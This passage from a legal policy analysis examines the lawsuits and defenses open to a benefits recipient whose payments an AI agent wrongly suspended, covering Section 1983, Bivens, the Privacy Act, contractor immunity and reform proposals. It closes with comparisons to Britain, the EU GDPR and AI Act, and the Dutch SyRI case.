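Section 1983 applies only to a "person" acting under state authority. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that a state is not a "person" under the statute, although Blegen describes the statute as allowing suits against states. State immunity also keeps most damages suits against states out of federal court.

The recipient can instead sue the official in charge for an order governing what the agency does in the future, as the Court allowed in *Ex parte Young* (1908). The order could restart her payments and require notice before the agent stops anyone else's, but it could not make the state pay what it already owes. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois officials had been slow to process aid for elderly, blind and disabled people, and a federal judge ordered them to pay the benefits people had missed. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the order,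 5 to 4, because the money would come from the state treasury.

In some states, including California and New York, counties run much of the benefits system. Counties and cities lack the state's immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) they are liable only for harm that their own policy or custom causes. The policy in *Monell* forced pregnant New York City employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it.

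Software makes this test easier to meet in one respect. If a caseworker cuts off a payment without warning, the county can call it one person's lapse. An AI agent that suspends payments before sending the letter usually does so because someone configured it that way, and it treats everyone it flags the same. The test is harder to meet when the agent makes a single bad match between two women, because no policy required that error. The recipient would have to show that officials knew about a pattern of such mistakes and ignored it.

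A person can also sue officials personally for damages. Each official is liable only for their own conduct, and qualified immunity protects them unless earlier cases clearly established the right at issue. That immunity ended the MiDAS case against the last two Michigan officials.

If the company is a state actor, most federal appeals courts apply the policy-or-custom rule to it as well. The company's choice of matching method would count as a policy, and so would a decision to keep running the agent after tests showed too many wrong flags. If an engineer looked up the recipient out of curiosity, the engineer might be personally liable at most, but not the company.

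Two Supreme Court cases address whether a contractor's staff get qualified immunity. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Court voted 5 to 4 to deny it to guards at a for-profit prison in Tennessee. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that competition and insurance already keep a private firm's employees from becoming too timid. He limited the ruling to firms that take on a large, lengthy task for profit with little direct government supervision. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court unanimously gave immunity to a private lawyer whom a California city had hired to question a firefighter it suspected of faking an illness. The lawyer had worked alongside city employees who had immunity.

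A company that runs a benefits agent for years resembles the prison firm. But an individual engineer claiming the lawyer's immunity would cite close work with agency staff, which also helped persuade Judge Lawson that the MiDAS contractors were state actors. That immunity would protect the engineer, but the company would probably remain liable, because courts have mostly refused to give firms qualified immunity.

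Carelessness alone does not violate due process. The Supreme Court held this in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), in which a prisoner had slipped on a pillow that a deputy left on the stairs. The recipient's claim is strong because her money stopped before anyone told her it would. If the agency had given her proper notice and a chance to respond, and the agent had simply misread her file, she would probably have no constitutional claim.

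Section 1983 also covers rights that Congress creates by statute, but this helps less than it used to. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Court held that conditions on federal funding rarely create rights that individuals can enforce. Many federal rules for state-run Medicaid and food aid are such conditions.

### If a federal official was responsible

Section 1983 does not cover federal officers. The Supreme Court supplied a partial substitute in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), which let Webster Bivens seek damages from narcotics agents who had searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. The Court approved two other kinds of Bivens claim by 1980 and has approved none since.

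The U.S. Supreme Court restated the current two-step test in *Goldey v. Fields* (2025). A judge first asks whether the case differs meaningfully from those three cases. If it does, the claim fails whenever there is reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow damages. Andrew Fields, a federal prisoner who said guards had repeatedly beaten him in solitary confinement, lost under this test. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Undo Win for Inmate Targeted for ‘Egregious’ Abuse* (2025) quotes the appeals court as having "little doubt" that he could have sued under Section 1983 if he had been in a state prison.

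The closest precedent for someone who lost benefits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988). The government had stopped three people's disability payments during a national review of the rolls. Two won back all the missed payments on appeal, while the third, James Chilicky, filed a new application and recovered only part. All three then sued one state official and two federal officials. According to a summary on Justia, they wanted damages for emotional distress and for the necessities they had gone without. The Court refused because Congress had already created an appeals system for Social Security, and that system did not have to provide "complete relief". Someone who lost benefits because of a software error would be seeking the same kind of damages, and the software's role would make no difference.

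Courts treat deliberate misuse of records the same way. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and, after he complained, prompted the IRS to look into his taxes. The Supreme Court rejected his damages claims for both the force and the retaliation.

The U.S. Supreme Court is now considering whether to go further in *Nielsen v. Watanabe* (2026), a prisoner's suit against a nurse over untreated pain, which it agreed to hear in June 2026. Law360's *Supreme Court Weighs Ending Decades-Old Bivens Doctrine* reports that the nurse asked the Court in November to overrule *Bivens*. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the Department of Justice asks the Court only to declare prisoners' medical claims obsolete and to leave *Bivens* itself for another case. Yemi's *Supreme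 Court poised to weaken key check on federal abuse* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that the justices seemed ready to reject the prisoner's claim but not to overturn *Bivens*.

The outcome will hardly affect benefits cases, which *Chilicky* already bars. The Court's reason for leaving damages to Congress is also more persuasive in benefits cases than in Fields's, because benefit appeals can at least restore the money, though they can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Schlanger (2026), in *Could this be the end of Bivens?*, argues that it will be up to Congress to restore accountability for federal officials' unconstitutional conduct.

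### If a company was working for the federal government

The Supreme Court has separately rejected Bivens claims against private contractors and their employees in two cases. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), a prisoner with a heart condition had a heart attack after staff at a privately run halfway house made him take the stairs. The Court held, 5 to 4, that nobody can bring a Bivens claim against a company. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), it refused, 8 to 1, to allow a Bivens claim against a private prison's employees over poor medical care, because the prisoner could sue them under state tort law.

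The reasoning in *Minneci* applies better to physical injuries than to harm from a bad database match. Every state lets people sue over careless medical treatment, but many restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses. A court might also find that a vendor owes no duty of care to the people whose files its software reads. A person harmed by a bad match could therefore lose her constitutional claim because a court assumes state law protects her, and then find that it does not.

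If state law gives her a claim, the company will argue that it shares the government's protection. The usual basis is *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), which concerned a contractor whose dikes in the Missouri River washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The contractor was not liable because the government had lawfully authorized the work and the contractor had done what it was told.

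The Supreme Court clarified the *Yearsley* defense in February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, said GEO forced detainees to clean common areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO claimed immunity as a federal contractor. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* provides a defense for contractors who obeyed the law, not immunity from suit. The defense fails if the government's instruction was illegal or the contractor went beyond it.

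If the federal contract in the hypothetical required the company to suspend payments before sending letters, and the company did so, the *Yearsley* defense should fail because the instructions violated the Privacy Act's rule on verifying matches. If the contract called only for a list of likely mismatches and the company decided to stop payments as well, the defense fails because the company exceeded its authority. The recipient would still need to prove a tort under state law.

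A related defense covers product design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the father of a drowned Marine pilot argued that his son's helicopter should have had a different escape hatch. The Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a product's design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of. The Court said this defense would not protect the manufacturer of an air conditioner for which the government specified only the cooling capacity, because the manufacturer could follow both the contract and a state's safety rules.

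In April 2026 the Supreme Court refused to extend this defense. Winston Hencely, a soldier in Afghanistan, was severely injured when a contractor's employee set off a suicide bomb, and the Army blamed the contractor, Fluor, for poor supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that the justices had to decide whether to extend *Boyle* to combat activities. They voted 6 to 3 to let Hencely's claims proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

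The government contractor defense from *Boyle v. United Technologies* usually won't protect an AI vendor, because agencies seldom specify how a model should compare names and addresses. The vendor would have a better argument if the agency had set the matching threshold itself after the vendor warned that this threshold would produce thousands of wrong flags. Even then, the defense might fail, because courts disagree about whether *Boyle* applies outside military contracts.

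### What the Privacy Act pays

The Privacy Act lets people sue a federal agency for damages, but not its contractors or employees. The recipient's best claim is that the agency kept an inaccurate record and made a decision against her because of it. She generally has two years to sue, and she faces two obstacles.

First, the agency must have acted in a way that was "intentional or willful", which courts describe as somewhat worse than gross negligence. An inadvertent error by the AI agent would not qualify. The agency's decision to let it suspend payments without the verification that the Act requires might qualify, since the statute is clear and the agency's lawyers should know it.

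She must also prove "actual damages". In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had put a miner's Social Security number on hearing notices that it sent to other people. He said this left him "torn . . . all to pieces", but he could show no other harm. The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000 for successful plaintiffs, but the Court held, 6 to 3, that only people who prove some actual damages can collect it.

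*FAA v. Cooper* (2012), which arose from a match between two agencies' records, decided what counts as actual damages. Investigators gave the Social Security Administration a list of about 45,000 pilots, which it compared with its disability files. The match revealed that Stanmore Cooper had told Social Security about his HIV infection but hidden it from the aviation authorities. Cooper sued over the emotional distress of having his diagnosis shared. By 5 to 3, the Court limited actual damages to proven financial loss. It reasoned that Congress gives up the government's immunity only in clear terms, and that "actual damages" was ambiguous. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that distress is usually the main harm from a privacy violation, so the ruling leaves many victims without compensation.

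The recipient has a stronger claim than Cooper because she lost money. Courts generally will not let people use the Privacy Act to reargue a benefits decision, so she would do better to claim the costs that followed from the suspension. A $35 overdraft fee might be enough to entitle her to the $1,000 minimum. If all 19,800 wrongly flagged people in the worked example could prove such a loss and willful conduct, the agency would owe at least $19.8 million.

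Prosecutors almost never use the Privacy Act's criminal penalties. The cases usually cited are a guilty plea in 1976 and an acquittal in 1997. Tax law is much stricter. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who leaked the tax returns of President Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. The tax code also lets taxpayers sue over careless disclosures and recover $1,000 for each one without proving a loss. If a contractor was at fault, the taxpayer can sue the contractor directly.

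### Tort claims and court orders

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees. A person must first file a claim with the agency and give it six months to respond. The Act does not make the government liable for its contractors' negligence, for misrepresentation or for discretionary policy choices. Another statute bars tort suits on claims that arise under the main Social Security program. Liability under the Act also depends on state law, so a violation of the Privacy Act is not enough by itself.

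Some agencies buy wage records from private firms, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires firms that sell reports about people to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. If one of those firms had mixed up the two women, the recipient might also be able to sue it under the Act, without showing state action. The Act allows damages for emotional distress.

A court order is often easier to get than money, because most immunities apply to claims for damages. But the recipient must face a continuing or future threat of harm, and the agency can often end her case by correcting her file. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction generally protects only the people who sued. To protect everyone the agent might flag, she would need a class action or a ruling that sets the agency's policy aside under the Administrative Procedure Act.

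| Claim | Defendant | Main bar | Available relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1983 | State agency | State immunity | None |
| Section 1983 | State official, as head of the agency | No order for past payments | Restarted payments, better procedures |
| Section 1983 | State or county official personally | Qualified immunity | Damages |
| Section 1983 | County or city | Harm must come from a policy or custom | Damages, court orders |
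| Section 1983 | Company working for a state or county | Must be a state actor, with a harmful policy or custom | Damages, court orders |
| Bivens | Federal official | *Chilicky* and the refusal to extend *Bivens* | None for lost benefits |
| Bivens | Company on federal work, or its staff | *Malesko* and *Minneci* | None |
| Privacy Act | Federal agency | Willful conduct and financial loss | Damages, access to and correction of records |
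| Tax code | United States, or the contractor at fault | Covers only tax information | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if higher |
| Federal Tort Claims Act | United States | Exceptions, including contractors' negligence | Compensation |
| State tort law | Company | Duty of care, *Yearsley*, *Boyle* | Damages |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Federal agency | Final action, no other adequate remedy | Order setting the policy aside |
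| Benefit appeal | Agency that runs the program | Deadlines and delay | Missed payments |

### What state actor status adds

Crawford and Schultz want courts to treat AI vendors as state actors to close the accountability gap. For work done for states, this would close much of the gap, since the company may be the only defendant who can be made to pay for the eviction. Blegen adds that plaintiffs can ask for punitive damages under Section 1983, though the Supreme Court does not allow those against cities and counties. Plaintiffs who win can also recover their lawyers' fees, and few lawyers would take a case about $900 a month otherwise.

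When the company works for a federal agency, the recipient could satisfy every state action test and still collect no damages from the company under the Constitution. She might get an injunction, because the Court said in *Malesko* that injunctions are the proper way to stop an entity from acting unconstitutionally. An injunction against the agency would usually achieve as much, so one against the company would matter mainly if the company still held her data, or a model trained on it, after the contract ended.

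State actor status also doesn't help people who suffered no constitutional violation. That includes people whose files an agent carelessly misread after fair notice, and probably most people who object only to an agency linking records it lawfully holds. Crawford and Schultz drew their main examples from state and local programs, where their proposal works best. But the largest collections of records are federal. Congress has provided no damages claim there, and a broader state action doctrine would not create one.

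### Proving what the software did

The recipient must first learn that an AI agent was involved, and the letter she received may not mention one. The agency may not know much about the agent either. Crawford and Schultz summarize the usual position of state governments as "we cannot be responsible for something we don’t understand." They also cite research which found that local governments had few records about how their algorithms were developed, because nobody had created the records or contractors had kept them.

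A plaintiff has to describe a plausible violation in her complaint before she can demand documents. If her complaint meets that standard, the vendor will probably object that its logs and tests are trade secrets. A judge can let her lawyers and experts see the material under a confidentiality order, but she then needs to pay for the experts.

She also has to prove who caused the mistake. The employer may have reported the wrong Social Security number, the wage database may have garbled it, the agent may have matched the wrong person, or an official may have ignored an obvious discrepancy. Each defendant has a reason to blame another, as defendants did in the MiDAS litigation. If someone kept the agent's query log, it could resolve much of the dispute.

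Delay favors the defendants, and an official who is denied qualified immunity can often appeal before trial, which may add years. But under *Menocal*, a contractor cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects its *Yearsley* defense. Menocal was detained in 2014, and his suit still had not gone to trial when the Supreme Court ruled in 2026.

An agency that is losing a lawsuit can also end the challenged practice before a final ruling. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended their licenses over unpaid court fines, and the state then repealed the law. The Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that the drivers could not recover their lawyers' fees because no court had finally ruled in their favor. A benefits agency could likewise switch off its AI agent after an early defeat and avoid paying the recipient's legal fees.

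## What reforms have been proposed, and what do other countries do?

In the benefits hypothetical, the agency can often link the recipient's records, its contractor is hard to sue, and courts may have no power to compensate her for an eviction. Most American proposals address one or two of these problems, and none of the main proposals would clearly let her collect damages from a company working for a federal agency. Britain, the European Union and the Netherlands have gone further in some respects, with mixed results.

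### Did government hand over power over other people?

Crawford and Schultz want courts to treat some AI vendors as state actors. Metzger would have courts examine the arrangement between the government and the company instead. In her view, people must be able to enforce constitutional limits on government power in court, but they need not always do so by suing the company. She would ask two questions:

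1. Has the government authorized a private party to deal with other people on its behalf?
2. If so, can those people enforce constitutional limits, or something equivalent, in another way?

Her test for acting on the government's behalf comes from agency law, which covers representatives such as a broker acting for a client. Both sides must agree to the relationship, and the government must have a right to control the work, even if it never uses that right. The nursing home in *Blum v. Yaretsky* would qualify, although the Supreme Court found no state action in that case. A company that only sells the government goods or advice for its own use would not qualify.

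Adequate safeguards could include an appeal to the agency and then to a court, enforceable duties in a statute or contract, or a real choice among providers. Without adequate safeguards, a judge would normally strike down the arrangement and leave the government to redesign it. The judge would apply the Constitution directly to the company only if no adequate alternative existed.

A company whose AI agent suspends payments would meet Metzger's test, because the company uses the agency's power over recipients and the agency can change the instructions. Recipients cannot choose another company. They can appeal, but under *Goldberg v. Kelly* an appeal after the money stops is too late for need-based benefits. A court would probably forbid the arrangement until the agency offered a review before stopping payments.

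If the company only lists likely mismatches, it is probably just an adviser. The case where an official approves 400 suspensions in a morning is still difficult, because the company's list effectively decides recipients' cases but the company never deals with them directly. The developer of the underlying model would almost certainly fall outside the test.

Metzger's approach would remove an agency's incentive to loosen its supervision of contractors, but it would do more to fix programs than to compensate people. She acknowledges that striking down an arrangement could disrupt services people urgently need. She also notes that treating companies as the government's representatives could entitle more of them to contractor immunity, which might bar a recipient's claim under state law. The Supreme Court has not adopted the theory and kept the older tests in its 2019 *Halleck* decision.

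### The Trahan blueprint

The Office of Congresswoman Trahan published ten recommendations for rewriting the Privacy Act in February 2026. The most important would make the law depend on why an agency uses personal data instead of how it files the data. Congress would rate the risk of each purpose, then set strict conditions for high-risk uses and drop the consent requirement for low-risk ones. The law would then cover an index that an AI agent searches only by meaning, as it would any other collection.

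The blueprint would also abolish the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions. Congress would list the permitted purposes in a statute, and staff would apply for access for one of those purposes instead of access to a whole database. A president could no longer create a new purpose by executive order. When the Department of Agriculture demanded states' food-aid records, it argued that President Trump's order on "information silos" had created such a purpose.

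Other recommendations concern oversight. A new office in Congress, or an expanded GAO, would receive automatic logs from high-risk systems and could issue nonbinding legal opinions. Each major agency would have a full-time chief privacy officer. One searchable public inventory would replace today's separate notices, matching agreements and privacy assessments. Trahan's staff take this idea from Estonia, where anyone can look up what each public database contains and which law authorizes it. Agencies would need approval for data they buy from brokers, through a program modeled on FedRAMP. They would also have to use privacy-protecting technology.

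Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, similarly argues for wider coverage and independent oversight. Moving oversight to Congress makes sense after inspectors general and privacy board members were removed in 2025. But the office's logs could themselves reveal a great deal about people, and rating every purpose would be an enormous job for a Congress that has not restructured the Act since 1974.

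### Bills in Congress

The most detailed bill is the U.S. Senate's *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025*, which Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced with three other Democrats. It keeps more of the current Privacy Act than Trahan's staff would.

| Gap | Trahan blueprint | Wyden bill |
|---|---|---|
| Records that staff don't look up by name | Covers all identifiable data an agency processes | Covers any group of such records kept by or for an agency |
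| Noncitizens | Covers everyone whose data the government processes | Covers everyone in the United States, plus citizens and permanent residents abroad |
| Need-to-know exception | Abolishes it | Requires a link to a published purpose |
| Routine use | Replaces it with a list set by Congress | Also requires the use to be reasonably necessary |
| Matches within one agency | Protects people according to risk | Mostly keeps the current exclusion |
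| Court orders | Allows them, including orders to delete data or models | Allows them, including early in a case |
| Damages | Adds emotional and reputational harm | Adds non-financial harm and punitive damages |
| Damages suits against vendors | No new right | No new right |

The Wyden bill would end the exclusion for the health department's fraud matches, so the rules on checking a match before stopping a benefit would cover more Medicare and Medicaid cases. It would not close the gap for data an agency has already imported. Officials who unlawfully disclosed records for personal gain could face ten years in prison. Most of the changes would take effect after two years, but those covering DOGE and its contractors would apply immediately.

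Senator Wyden (2025) emphasized that S. 1208 would let people quickly get a court order to stop illegal conduct. That would help plaintiffs who now must rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, although they would still need standing. The Senate referred the bill to its homeland security committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *S. 1208 (119th) Bill Overview*, still lists it there.

A newer bill, the Federal Data Stewardship Act, reached the House on December 3, 2026. According to Congresswoman April McClain Delaney's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), it would let Americans hold the administration accountable for disregarding the privacy of their data. The bill will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Trahan's staff wrote their blueprint partly for the next Congress.

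The Republican-backed SECURE Data Act, which a House subcommittee debated in June, would set a national standard for consumer privacy. Prokerala's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that critics think the bill would weaken stronger state laws. Because the bill concerns consumer data, it would probably have little effect on a government agency's own files.

### What states require of their own agencies

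Some states already regulate how their agencies use AI. Connecticut requires an agency to assess an AI system for unlawful discrimination before using it. Montana requires a responsible person to review AI recommendations and decisions that could affect someone's rights. Since January 2026, Texas agencies have had to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The state also bans government "social scoring". Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so people cannot sue under it.

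California requires an annual inventory of high-risk automated systems in state government, but the inventory does little good if agencies can leave out their riskiest tools by classifying them as lower-risk. The news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had answered the first survey and that none had listed a high-risk system. Yet in 2020 the state's unemployment agency had used a vendor's fraud scores to pause 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate.

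State laws like these can protect people in state-run programs, which the Privacy Act mostly does not cover. But a state cannot tell the Social Security Administration how to run its systems.

### Would reform do more harm than good?

Cost is a serious objection. Trahan's staff concede that agencies could not carry out their recommendations without more money and skilled employees. Liability could also drive away suppliers, mainly under Crawford and Schultz's proposal, since neither the blueprint nor the Wyden bill would let people sue vendors for damages. Metzger notes that her approach would avoid some of the cost because the government would not have to compensate contractors for constitutional liability.

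Critics can also argue that tighter rules would slow fraud detection. If an agency found a new scam and needed another agency's data, it might have to wait years for Congress to approve the purpose. This is the best argument against abolishing routine uses altogether. But Trahan's staff point out that agencies often need months or years to update their notices under the current Act, even for harmless uses.

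Some fraud checks can also work without a central collection of names. The National Accuracy Clearinghouse finds people enrolled for food aid in two states at once. Each state converts names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into coded values before sending them, and the system compares the codes. It began in February 2024 and included 11 states by late 2025. The Department of Agriculture expects every state to join by October 2027. The method is better suited to checking for duplicates than to open-ended searches for suspicious patterns.

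Existing law might be enough if agencies obeyed it. Judges have already found violations of current statutes at the IRS and the government's personnel office. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) blames both "deliberate agency non-compliance" and overbroad exceptions. An agency that ignores the present Act might also ignore a new one, which is a good reason to start with stronger remedies, such as court orders and compensation for non-financial harm. These would make both old and new duties easier to enforce.

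### Britain: private bodies with public functions

Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 binds private bodies when they exercise "functions of a public nature", unless the particular act is private. On its face, this sets by statute when private bodies are bound, which American judges decide using the state action tests.

The leading test case was *YL v. Birmingham City Council* (2007). An 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease lived in a private care home at the council's expense, and the company wanted her to leave after a dispute with her family. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled 3 to 2 that the company was not performing a public function. The majority treated the company as an ordinary business providing care under a contract, much as the U.S. Supreme Court had in *Blum*.

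Parliament reversed the result for publicly arranged residential care in 2008, and a 2014 statute extended that change to some care in people's own homes. A resident in the same position can now rely on human rights law against the company itself and may be able to get damages. Congress has passed no comparable law for contractors that run federal benefits programs.

But Parliament fixed the problem only for care, and in 2025 it had to extend that fix to some private mental health care. A private company performing another service still faces the uncertain general test. A company that decided benefit claims would have a hard time arguing that its work was private, while one that only supplied the software would have a much better case.

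### The European Union: duties for both agency and vendor

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes duties directly on both the agency and its contractor. The "controller", usually the agency, decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data for the controller and must follow its documented instructions. If the processor starts deciding the purposes, it counts as a controller. People can seek compensation from either for harm it is responsible for, including distress, which the Privacy Act does not cover.

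The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had produced a credit score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

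That reasoning could apply to an AI vendor whose recommendations an official approves without real review. American law has no equivalent general rule. Even under the GDPR, an agency may not need a human decision-maker, because governments can authorize automated decisions by statute if they provide suitable safeguards.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that help decide whether people receive public benefits. Suppliers must test such systems and build in logging and human oversight, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and people can ask for an explanation. These high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Bans on a few practices, including some social scoring, have applied since February 2025. For now, the GDPR therefore remains the main EU law governing AI systems used in benefits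 decisions.

### The Netherlands: a court rejects linked records

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for benefit and tax fraud. A 2014 law let agencies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. Software compared the combined records with a secret risk model and flagged people for investigation. Agencies used SyRI mainly in poorer neighborhoods.

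Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology to do it. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its factors, and it did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them. The court could not check whether the system discriminated, so it found the safeguards inadequate. The government did not appeal.

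The plaintiffs who challenged SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to flag possible fraud, did not have to prove that it had caused anyone to lose a payment. An American challenge to the same linking of records would face problems with standing and with a constitutional privacy right that the Supreme Court has only assumed to exist. The Dutch judges also treated secrecy as a reason to strike down the whole system, while American rulings on secret formulas mostly protected people who stood to lose a benefit or a job.

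The victory did not end harmful data use in the Netherlands. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in December 2021, long after many families had fallen into debt. In 2025 a new law, which critics call "Super SyRI", began letting certain partnerships of public and private bodies pool data about crime and fraud.
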